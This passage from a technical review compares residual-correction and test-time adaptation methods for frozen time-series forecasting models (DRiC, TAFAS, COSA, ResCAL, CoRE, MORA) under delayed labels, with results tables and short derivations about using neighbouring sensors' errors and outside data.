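| Repeat the previous day | 3.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 528 B |
| COSA | 5.9% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 8.7 MB |
| TAFAS | 7.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 103 MB |
| PETSA | 7.6% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 9.0% | 21 MB |
| Least squares bank | 8.8% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 10 MB |
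| DRiC-G | 9.2% | 12.4% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 19 kB |
| ELF | 13.0% | 14.7% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 37 MB |
| DRiC-L8 | 14.55% | 16.1% | 10.1% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 2.2 MB |

The pooled version needs very little memory but loses most of the gain on Electricity. Different series evidently need different corrections, as the tests of ST-TTC on San Diego sensors also suggested. ELF was more accurate than DRiC-L8 on Traffic but used 17 times as much memory.

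Reusing the recent readings contributed to DRiC's gain. Without the latest input block and the last reading, the average error reduction fell from 14.55% to 11.2%. The audit found the same effect, but stronger, on ETTm1 with its own PatchTST. Rescaling and shifting the forecast reduced the error only from 1.14 to 1.13, while adding the two features based on past readings reduced it to 0.65. The backbone had also received most of these readings, which suggests misfit. A regression fitted once might therefore achieve much of the gain, but the DRiC study did not test one.

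### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies find that simple regressions generally do better than adapters trained by gradient steps. But TAFAS, PETSA and COSA reduce the error by 6% to 8% on average in one study, while in the other they barely reduce it except on ETTm1.

One difference is that the DRiC study tuned the learning rates of TAFAS, PETSA and COSA separately for each dataset, backbone and seed, using earlier data, while the audit kept the repository's default settings. Gradient updates can be very sensitive to tuning. When the audit tried 12 settings of its own gradient-trained corrections, 3 to 11 of them diverged for each combination of dataset and backbone.

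The DRiC study also applied its blending weight to every method, so it tested each adapter with a safety mechanism that the adapter does not normally have. The effect is clearest for the crudest method, which repeats the last reading. This method had 15 times the frozen model's error on Electricity in the audit, but with the blending weight in the DRiC study, it produced a change of 0.00%. Blending can explain why the adapters did so little harm, but it cannot explain why they helped.

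The quality of the backbone probably explains more of the gains. The least squares bank is a useful check because it has no learning rate to tune. On Traffic, it reduced the error by 10.4% in the DRiC study but by only 0.9% on the PatchTST model released with the adapters. On the audit's own PatchTST, which was less accurate, it reduced the error by 13% without any blending weight. DRiC-L8 also reduced the error of the DRiC study's PatchTST, which lacks instance normalisation, by 17.7%, compared with 11.2% for iTransformer, which has it.

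The data splits also differ. The audit used a quarter of each dataset for training and 70% for testing, while the DRiC study used half for each. The audit's shorter training period and longer test period should leave more for an adapter to correct, so the split alone is unlikely to explain the audit's poor results. The DRiC study also left out DynaTTA, which was the best of the four adapters on ETTm1. Running the audit's adapters with tuned learning rates, and then adding the blending weight, would show how much the tuning and the weight each contribute.

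Results from Kim and colleagues fall in between. With DLinear on seven datasets, PETSA reduced the squared error by 3.6% on average and TAFAS by 1.7%. Both methods could learn from partly observed labels. Most of the improvement came from the exchange-rate dataset. On the other six, PETSA reduced the error by an average of 0.9%, while TAFAS raised it by 0.8%.

### Limiting the harm

Kim and colleagues designed their own method to avoid making a forecast much worse. It averages three forecasts: the frozen one, one with a correction fitted once on training errors, and one with a correction that keeps learning. After each matured label, it multiplies the weight of forecast k by

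e^(−0.1 · ℓ_k),

where ℓ_k is that forecast's squared error divided by the frozen model's usual error, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two forecasts start with equal weights and have losses of 1.0 and 1.5, the worse one keeps less than 1% of the weight after 100 updates. The method stores every forecast when it is issued and scores that stored version, which rules out the kind of leak that may have affected the audit's selection rule.

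Delay is still a problem at the start, because no label becomes available during the first H steps. On exchange rates with PatchTST, the correction that keeps learning raised the error by 65% on its own. When it was combined with the frozen model, starting from equal weights, the result was 5.8% worse than the frozen model alone. Kim and colleagues therefore run the weighting on earlier held-out data first. The combination then started with almost no weight on the harmful correction and matched the frozen model.

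Across seven datasets and four backbones, the full combination reduced the error by 4.0% on average and by up to 11.5%, and raised it by at most 0.15%. The correction fitted once was slightly safer but reduced the error by only 2.2% on average. On the operators' electricity demand forecasts, the combination reduced the average error in all seven zones, by between 0.1% (Belgium) and 57% (Hungary). In Denmark, it reduced the error by 0.5%, although the correction that keeps learning raised it by 85% when used alone.

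The protection fails when a correction changes quickly compared with the delay. Adding PETSA's adapter as a fourth forecast made the combination on ETTh2 worse than all four of its members, because each weight reflected an adapter that had since changed. Lowering the adapter's learning rate tenfold solved the problem, although Kim and colleagues chose that rate after seeing the test results. The protection can also fail when there is too little data to fit the correction. On exchange rates with DLinear and a 192-step horizon, only 120 forecasts were available for fitting, and the combination was 23% worse than the frozen model.

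Labels can also change after they arrive. European grid operators publish a provisional demand figure within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. For Italy, the two differed by 9.4% on average. A combination that learned from the provisional figures reduced the error measured against them by 10%, but raised the error against the settled figures by 6%. If the settled value is higher by b, every forecast's error shifts by b, and so does the error of any weighted average:

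Σ w_k(e_k + b) = Σ w_k e_k + b, because the weights sum to one.

No choice of weights can remove this shared error. When the combination learned from the settled figures instead, after a further delay of 30 days, it reduced the error for Italy by 50%, a far better result than when it learned immediately from the wrong labels.

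## Using errors at other places and outside information

Most corrections tested under label delay learn from one series at a time. A sensor network also provides errors from other places, some early enough to help.

### What a neighbour's error is worth

Suppose the residuals at two sensors, R₁ and R₂, average zero, have the same variance V and have a correlation of c. If R₂ is already known, the best linear correction for the first sensor is cR₂, which leaves

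E[(R₁ − cR₂)²] = V(1 − c²).

Correcting a forecast with the neighbour's error removes a share c² of the squared error, where c is the correlation between the two errors. If the residuals are jointly normal, no other use of the neighbour's error does better. The reduction is 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 49% at 0.7. Copying the neighbour's error in full helps only when the correlation is above 0.5, as with a sensor's own old errors.

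R₂ must be known before it can be used in a correction, but at 9:00 nobody knows the neighbour's error for 9:30. A correlation between errors at the same moment is useful mainly when data from one place arrive sooner than data from another, for example when a live sensor stands near a counter that staff read once a week. Otherwise, the useful correlation is between the coming error at one sensor and an earlier error at the other.

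The first sensor also has past errors of its own. Let a be the correlation of its coming error with its own latest known error, b the correlation with the neighbour's latest known error, and c the correlation between those two known errors. Adding the neighbour's error to the sensor's own removes a further share

(b − ac)² / (1 − c²).

If both sensors' errors simply persist and fade at the same rate, b equals ac and the neighbour's error adds nothing. For example, if a = 0.5 and c = 0.6, then b = 0.3. The neighbour's error alone would remove 9%, but the sensor's own error removes 25%, and using both also removes 25%.

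Errors at a neighbouring sensor help correct a forecast when they later spread to the sensor being forecast. Suppose a queue takes 15 minutes to spread from sensor B to sensor A, and A's error 15 minutes ahead has a correlation of a = 0.3 with A's current error and b = 0.6 with B's. The two current errors have a correlation of c = 0.2. Correcting the 15-minute forecast with A's current error alone then removes 9% of the error variance, and using both errors removes 39%. For a forecast an hour ahead, the correction would need B's error 45 minutes from now, which isn't available when the forecast is made.

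### ResCAL

*Residual Correction in Real-Time Traffic Forecasting* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) presents ResCAL, an early method that uses both kinds of past error to correct the forecasts of frozen traffic models. At each step, ResCAL compares the newest reading with the earlier forecasts for that time, using only readings already available. At 9:00, this gives the error of the five-minute forecast issued at 8:55, the error of the ten-minute forecast issued at 8:50, and so on back to the hour-ahead forecast issued at 8:00. A small graph network takes the last 12 sets of errors from all sensors, together with the last 12 readings, and estimates the error of the current forecast at every sensor and forecast step. Although the network's weights stay fixed after training, its corrections change as new errors come in.

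The experiments used speeds from METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, with the last 20% of each record held out for testing. The table gives the MAE without and with ResCAL. STAWnet is an attention network that learns its own links between sensors.

| Backbone | METR-LA, 15 min | METR-LA, 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | PEMS-BAY, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 3.33 → 2.98 | 4.32 → 4.10 | 2.15 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.27 |
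| DCRNN | 3.17 → 3.05 | 4.02 → 3.98 | 1.40 → 1.37 | 2.21 → 2.16 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.88 → 2.88 | 3.91 → 3.87 | 1.37 → 1.36 | 2.03 → 2.03 |
| STAWnet | 2.87 → 2.85 | 3.78 → 3.77 | 1.37 → 1.36 | 2.01 → 2.01 |

The large gains are all for STGCN, which seems to have been poorly trained. Ma and colleagues later measured an average MAE of 3.11 for uncorrected STGCN on METR-LA. In the ResCAL tests, STGCN's error halfway through the horizon was 3.74 before correction and 3.47 after. ResCAL also uses the same kind of layers as Graph WaveNet, which gained almost nothing from correction, so it may have helped STGCN mostly by processing the same readings better.

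Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that ResCAL's improvement comes from the past errors, because STGCN got slightly worse when they gave it either as many extra weights as ResCAL adds or an input window twice as long. But a longer window contains everything the shorter one does, so the higher error may only mean that the training settings no longer suited the model. A better test would keep ResCAL's network and withhold the past errors, first only the neighbours' and then all of them.

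The paper puts most weight on "event situations", the 20% of cases where the backbone's error was largest. Because these cases are selected by the backbone's error, a corrected forecast can look better on them even if it is no better overall. For DCRNN on PEMS-BAY at 60 minutes, the MAE in these cases fell from 7.50 to 6.94, which alone should lower the overall MAE by 0.11. The overall MAE fell by only 0.05, so the correction must have made the remaining forecasts worse by about 0.08 on average.

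Later research has confirmed that past errors contain useful information. In their study of delayed outcomes, Kim and colleagues found that DLinear's residuals were correlated over time on all five datasets, though strongly only on Weather. Most later correctors, however, treat each series separately. *Spatiotemporal Residual Regularization with Kronecker Product Structure for Traffic Forecasting* (2022) is an exception that models the residuals at all sensors and steps as jointly normal during training. With 207 sensors and 12 steps, the full covariance matrix has about 3.1 million distinct entries. A Kronecker product of one matrix for space and one for time needs only about 21,600.

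A single product of this kind would also imply that b = ac, so a neighbour's past errors would add no information beyond the sensor's own. The paper avoids this restriction by using a sum of several products, which can represent errors that travel between sensors.

### Letting corrections interact

Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng (2026), in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting*, bring other series back into the correction. Their method, CoRE, runs on top of an existing adapter, usually COSA, the output adapter from Im and Kwon:

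1. The adapter computes a separate correction for each variable.
2. CoRE averages these corrections over all variables.
3. A small network, shared by all variables, takes each variable's own correction and the average, and computes a refinement.
4. CoRE multiplies the refinement by a number between −1 and 1, which depends on the frequencies in the current input window, and adds it to the variable's correction.

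The adapter and CoRE learn together as labels arrive.

Deng and colleagues argue for combining corrections instead of forecasts because adding one variable's forecast to another's also adds its error. If a method adds 0.1 times the forecast for variable 2 to the forecast for variable 1, and the forecast for variable 2 is 40 too high, the error adds 4 to the forecast for variable 1. Corrections can be wrong too, and they acknowledge that their argument does not prove that combining corrections is more accurate. In their tests, the two approaches were close at 96 steps. At 336 steps with DLinear, combining corrections reduced the frozen model's squared error by 33.3%, and combining forecasts reduced it by 19.8%.

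The next table shows how much CoRE reduced the mean squared error of the adapter it was added to, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. The standard datasets are the four ETT sets, Weather and exchange rates.

| Adapter | Backbone | Data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSA | Seven backbones | Six standard datasets | 10.6% |
| TAFAS | DLinear | Six standard datasets | 4.5% |
| Plain two-layer network | Seven backbones | Six standard datasets | 3.7% |
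| COSA | DLinear | Electricity | 7.4% |
| COSA | DLinear | Traffic | 0.5% |
| COSA | MICN, a convolutional network | Traffic | 3.7% |

CoRE helps least at short horizons and on Traffic, the only road-sensor dataset. Adding it to COSA raised the error on Traffic with DLinear by 1.3% at 720 steps. Adding it to TAFAS left the error on ETTh1 unchanged at 96 steps and raised the error on ETTh2 by 5% at 720 steps. At 96 steps, COSA with CoRE was sometimes less accurate than the frozen model, for example on ETTh2 with DLinear (an error of 0.243 against 0.232).

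The results with COSA may also depend on using labels before they would be available. For DLinear on exchange rates at 720 steps, the error fell from 0.838 for the frozen model to 0.147 with COSA and 0.124 with CoRE. This dataset has 7,588 daily readings, and the usual test period is the last fifth, which allows about 800 forecasts of 720 days. The first complete label becomes available after 720 days, so only about the last 80 forecasts could benefit from any label in the test period. For the average error to fall by 85%, the first nine tenths of the forecasts would have to account for less than 15% of the total error. Early labels are a more likely explanation, although Deng and colleagues describe their procedure as free of leaks. With TAFAS in the same setting, CoRE reduced the error only from 0.828 to 0.822.

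It is also unclear how much the exchange between variables contributes. When each variable's refinement used only its own correction, CoRE still improved on COSA by 7.1%, compared with 9.7% for the full method on the same three backbones. But giving COSA a similar number of extra weights, also without exchange, improved it by only 1%. The two tests support opposite conclusions, possibly because the two versions were set up and trained differently.

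An average over all variables can represent only errors that share a direction. If a closure diverts 40 vehicles from one road to another, the right corrections are −40 and +40, which average to zero. Deng and colleagues point out that a single pattern accounts for an average of 73% of the variation in the corrections. That pattern can have opposite signs for different variables, as in the road example, so the 73% figure does not show that an average over all variables is informative. A road network would need an average over selected neighbours, with a sign for each link. ReLearner's graph smoothing can learn such signs, but it works on internal representations, not observed errors.

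### Sensors with no error history

A newly installed sensor has no past errors, so any correction must at first use errors at other places or outside information. No test of ResCAL or CoRE covers this case. A simple model shows which of this information can help a new sensor and for how long.

Suppose the forecasts at similar sensors are too low by 3 vehicles on average, and that this bias varies between sensors with a standard deviation of τ = 2. At each sensor, single errors vary around the bias with a standard deviation of σ = 10. After n independent errors, the best estimate of the new sensor's bias gives its own average error the weight

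w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

and the average bias of the other sensors the weight 1 − w. Here σ²/τ² is 25. The table gives the expected squared error that remains on top of the unavoidable 100.

| Past errors at the new sensor | No correction | Own errors only | Other sensors' average | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | not available | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 20 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
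| 100 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The borrowed correction is better until the sensor has 25 independent errors, which could take more than a day to collect, as in the earlier example of a constant bias. After that, ignoring the sensor's own errors only makes the correction less accurate.

Using other sensors' errors to correct a new sensor's forecasts works only if the other sensors' biases have something in common. If those biases average zero, the pooled correction is also zero and the forecasts don't improve. Choosing sensors on the same road can help, but a sensor on a parallel road may have the opposite bias. In the Anaheim road data from Jia and Benson, residuals were far more similar between lanes that follow one another than between other lanes at the same junction, so distance alone is a poor basis for choosing sensors.

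Separate corrections did better in the tests of both DRiC and ST-TTC (the latter in *Learning with Calibration*), but those tests measured average errors over long periods, not errors on a sensor's first day. ST-TTC starts every new sensor with zero adjustment. An easy test would be to start each new sensor with the average of its neighbours' adjustments instead and compare the errors over the first few days.

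### MORA and the same input window

The title of the paper on MORA promises "coarse future signals", which sounds like outside information about the future. In fact Li and colleagues estimate these signals from the input window, the clock and patterns in the training data. For a 96-step forecast, MORA works as follows:

1. It divides the horizon into 24 intervals of four steps and estimates the average value in each. Some estimates are simple, such as repeating the latest reading, repeating the most recent cycle or following a daily and weekly template. Another comes from a ridge regression on features of the window and the time of day.
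2. It subtracts the backbone's average for each interval from the simple estimates and converts the differences into a smooth correction, scaled by how reliable such differences were in the training data.
3. It compares the regression's estimates with the corrected forecast and makes a second correction in the same way.
4. It rescales the sum of the two corrections with factors fitted on validation data and adds it to the forecast.

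If the backbone predicts an average of 110 for an interval and MORA estimates 120, the difference is +10. If the true average turns out to be 116, 6 of the 10 came from the backbone's error and 4 from MORA's own, so MORA has to scale the difference down.

MORA lowered the squared error in 96.2% of 288 combinations of backbone, dataset and horizon. The average reduction was 7.2% on eight datasets with horizons of 96 to 720 steps, and 28.1% on four PEMS traffic datasets with horizons of 12 to 96. The gains on PEMS grew with the horizon. For the graph-based model TimeFilter on PEMS07, they rose from 3.9% at 12 steps to 25.3% at 96.

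As with DeepBooTS, the short input window probably explains this pattern, because a forecast eight hours ahead is for a time of day that the window does not include. MORA provides information about usual traffic at that hour. Tests with pretrained forecasting models support this explanation. Across three such models, MORA reduced the error by 24.0% when they received 96 past readings, but by only 6.9% when they received 512. On solar power data, the reduction for Chronos-2 fell from 59% to 0.2%. In that dataset, 96 readings cover 16 hours, while 512 cover three and a half days, which is enough for the model to find the daily cycle without MORA.

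MORA's particular design seems to matter less than its inputs. Directly regressing TimeFilter's residuals on the same features reduced the squared error on ETTm1 from 0.313 to 0.300, slightly below MORA's 0.304. MORA had lower error on Weather (0.148 against 0.150) and Solar (0.173 against 0.181).

For DLinear on Weather, the linear probe from Li and colleagues had a typical correlation of 0.471 with the actual average error over the horizon, which by the c² rule is enough to remove about 22% of that error's variance. On ETTm1 the correlation was 0.008, enough to remove almost none of it. MORA still reduced DLinear's squared error there by 10%, perhaps because MORA also uses the clock and the template.

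### Information from outside the record

A correction can therefore improve a forecast by processing the input window better, adding stored patterns and the time, or adding information that none of these contain. A better backbone can match the first improvement with the same inputs, and the second if it receives a longer window or the time of day, but the third requires outside data.

If a crash has just happened out of range of the two sensors that both read 100, MORA receives the same readings and hour as on a normal day, so it makes the same correction. With an accident report, a correction could predict 140 on one road and 60 on the other before either sensor registers the change. Unlike a neighbour's error, notice of a planned closure can help at every horizon. Kim and colleagues cite one method that picks out the least reliable forecasts and revises them using outside variables and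 similar past cases.

Researchers can find out which kind of gain a correction provides by retraining the backbone with everything the correction receives. If the retrained backbone alone does as well as the original backbone with the correction, the gain came from the added inputs, and a user who can retrain the model does not need the correction. If the model is available only through a commercial interface, the correction may still be the only way to add those inputs.

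Outside data also have to exist when the forecast is issued. An archive contains the measured rainfall for the next hour, but a live system has only a rain forecast. If rain accounts for 20 of the 100 units of noise in the earlier example, and the forecast effect of rain has a correlation of 0.7 with the actual effect, the correction can remove 0.7² × 20, or about 10 units. A correction fitted on measured rain would react too strongly to forecast rain.
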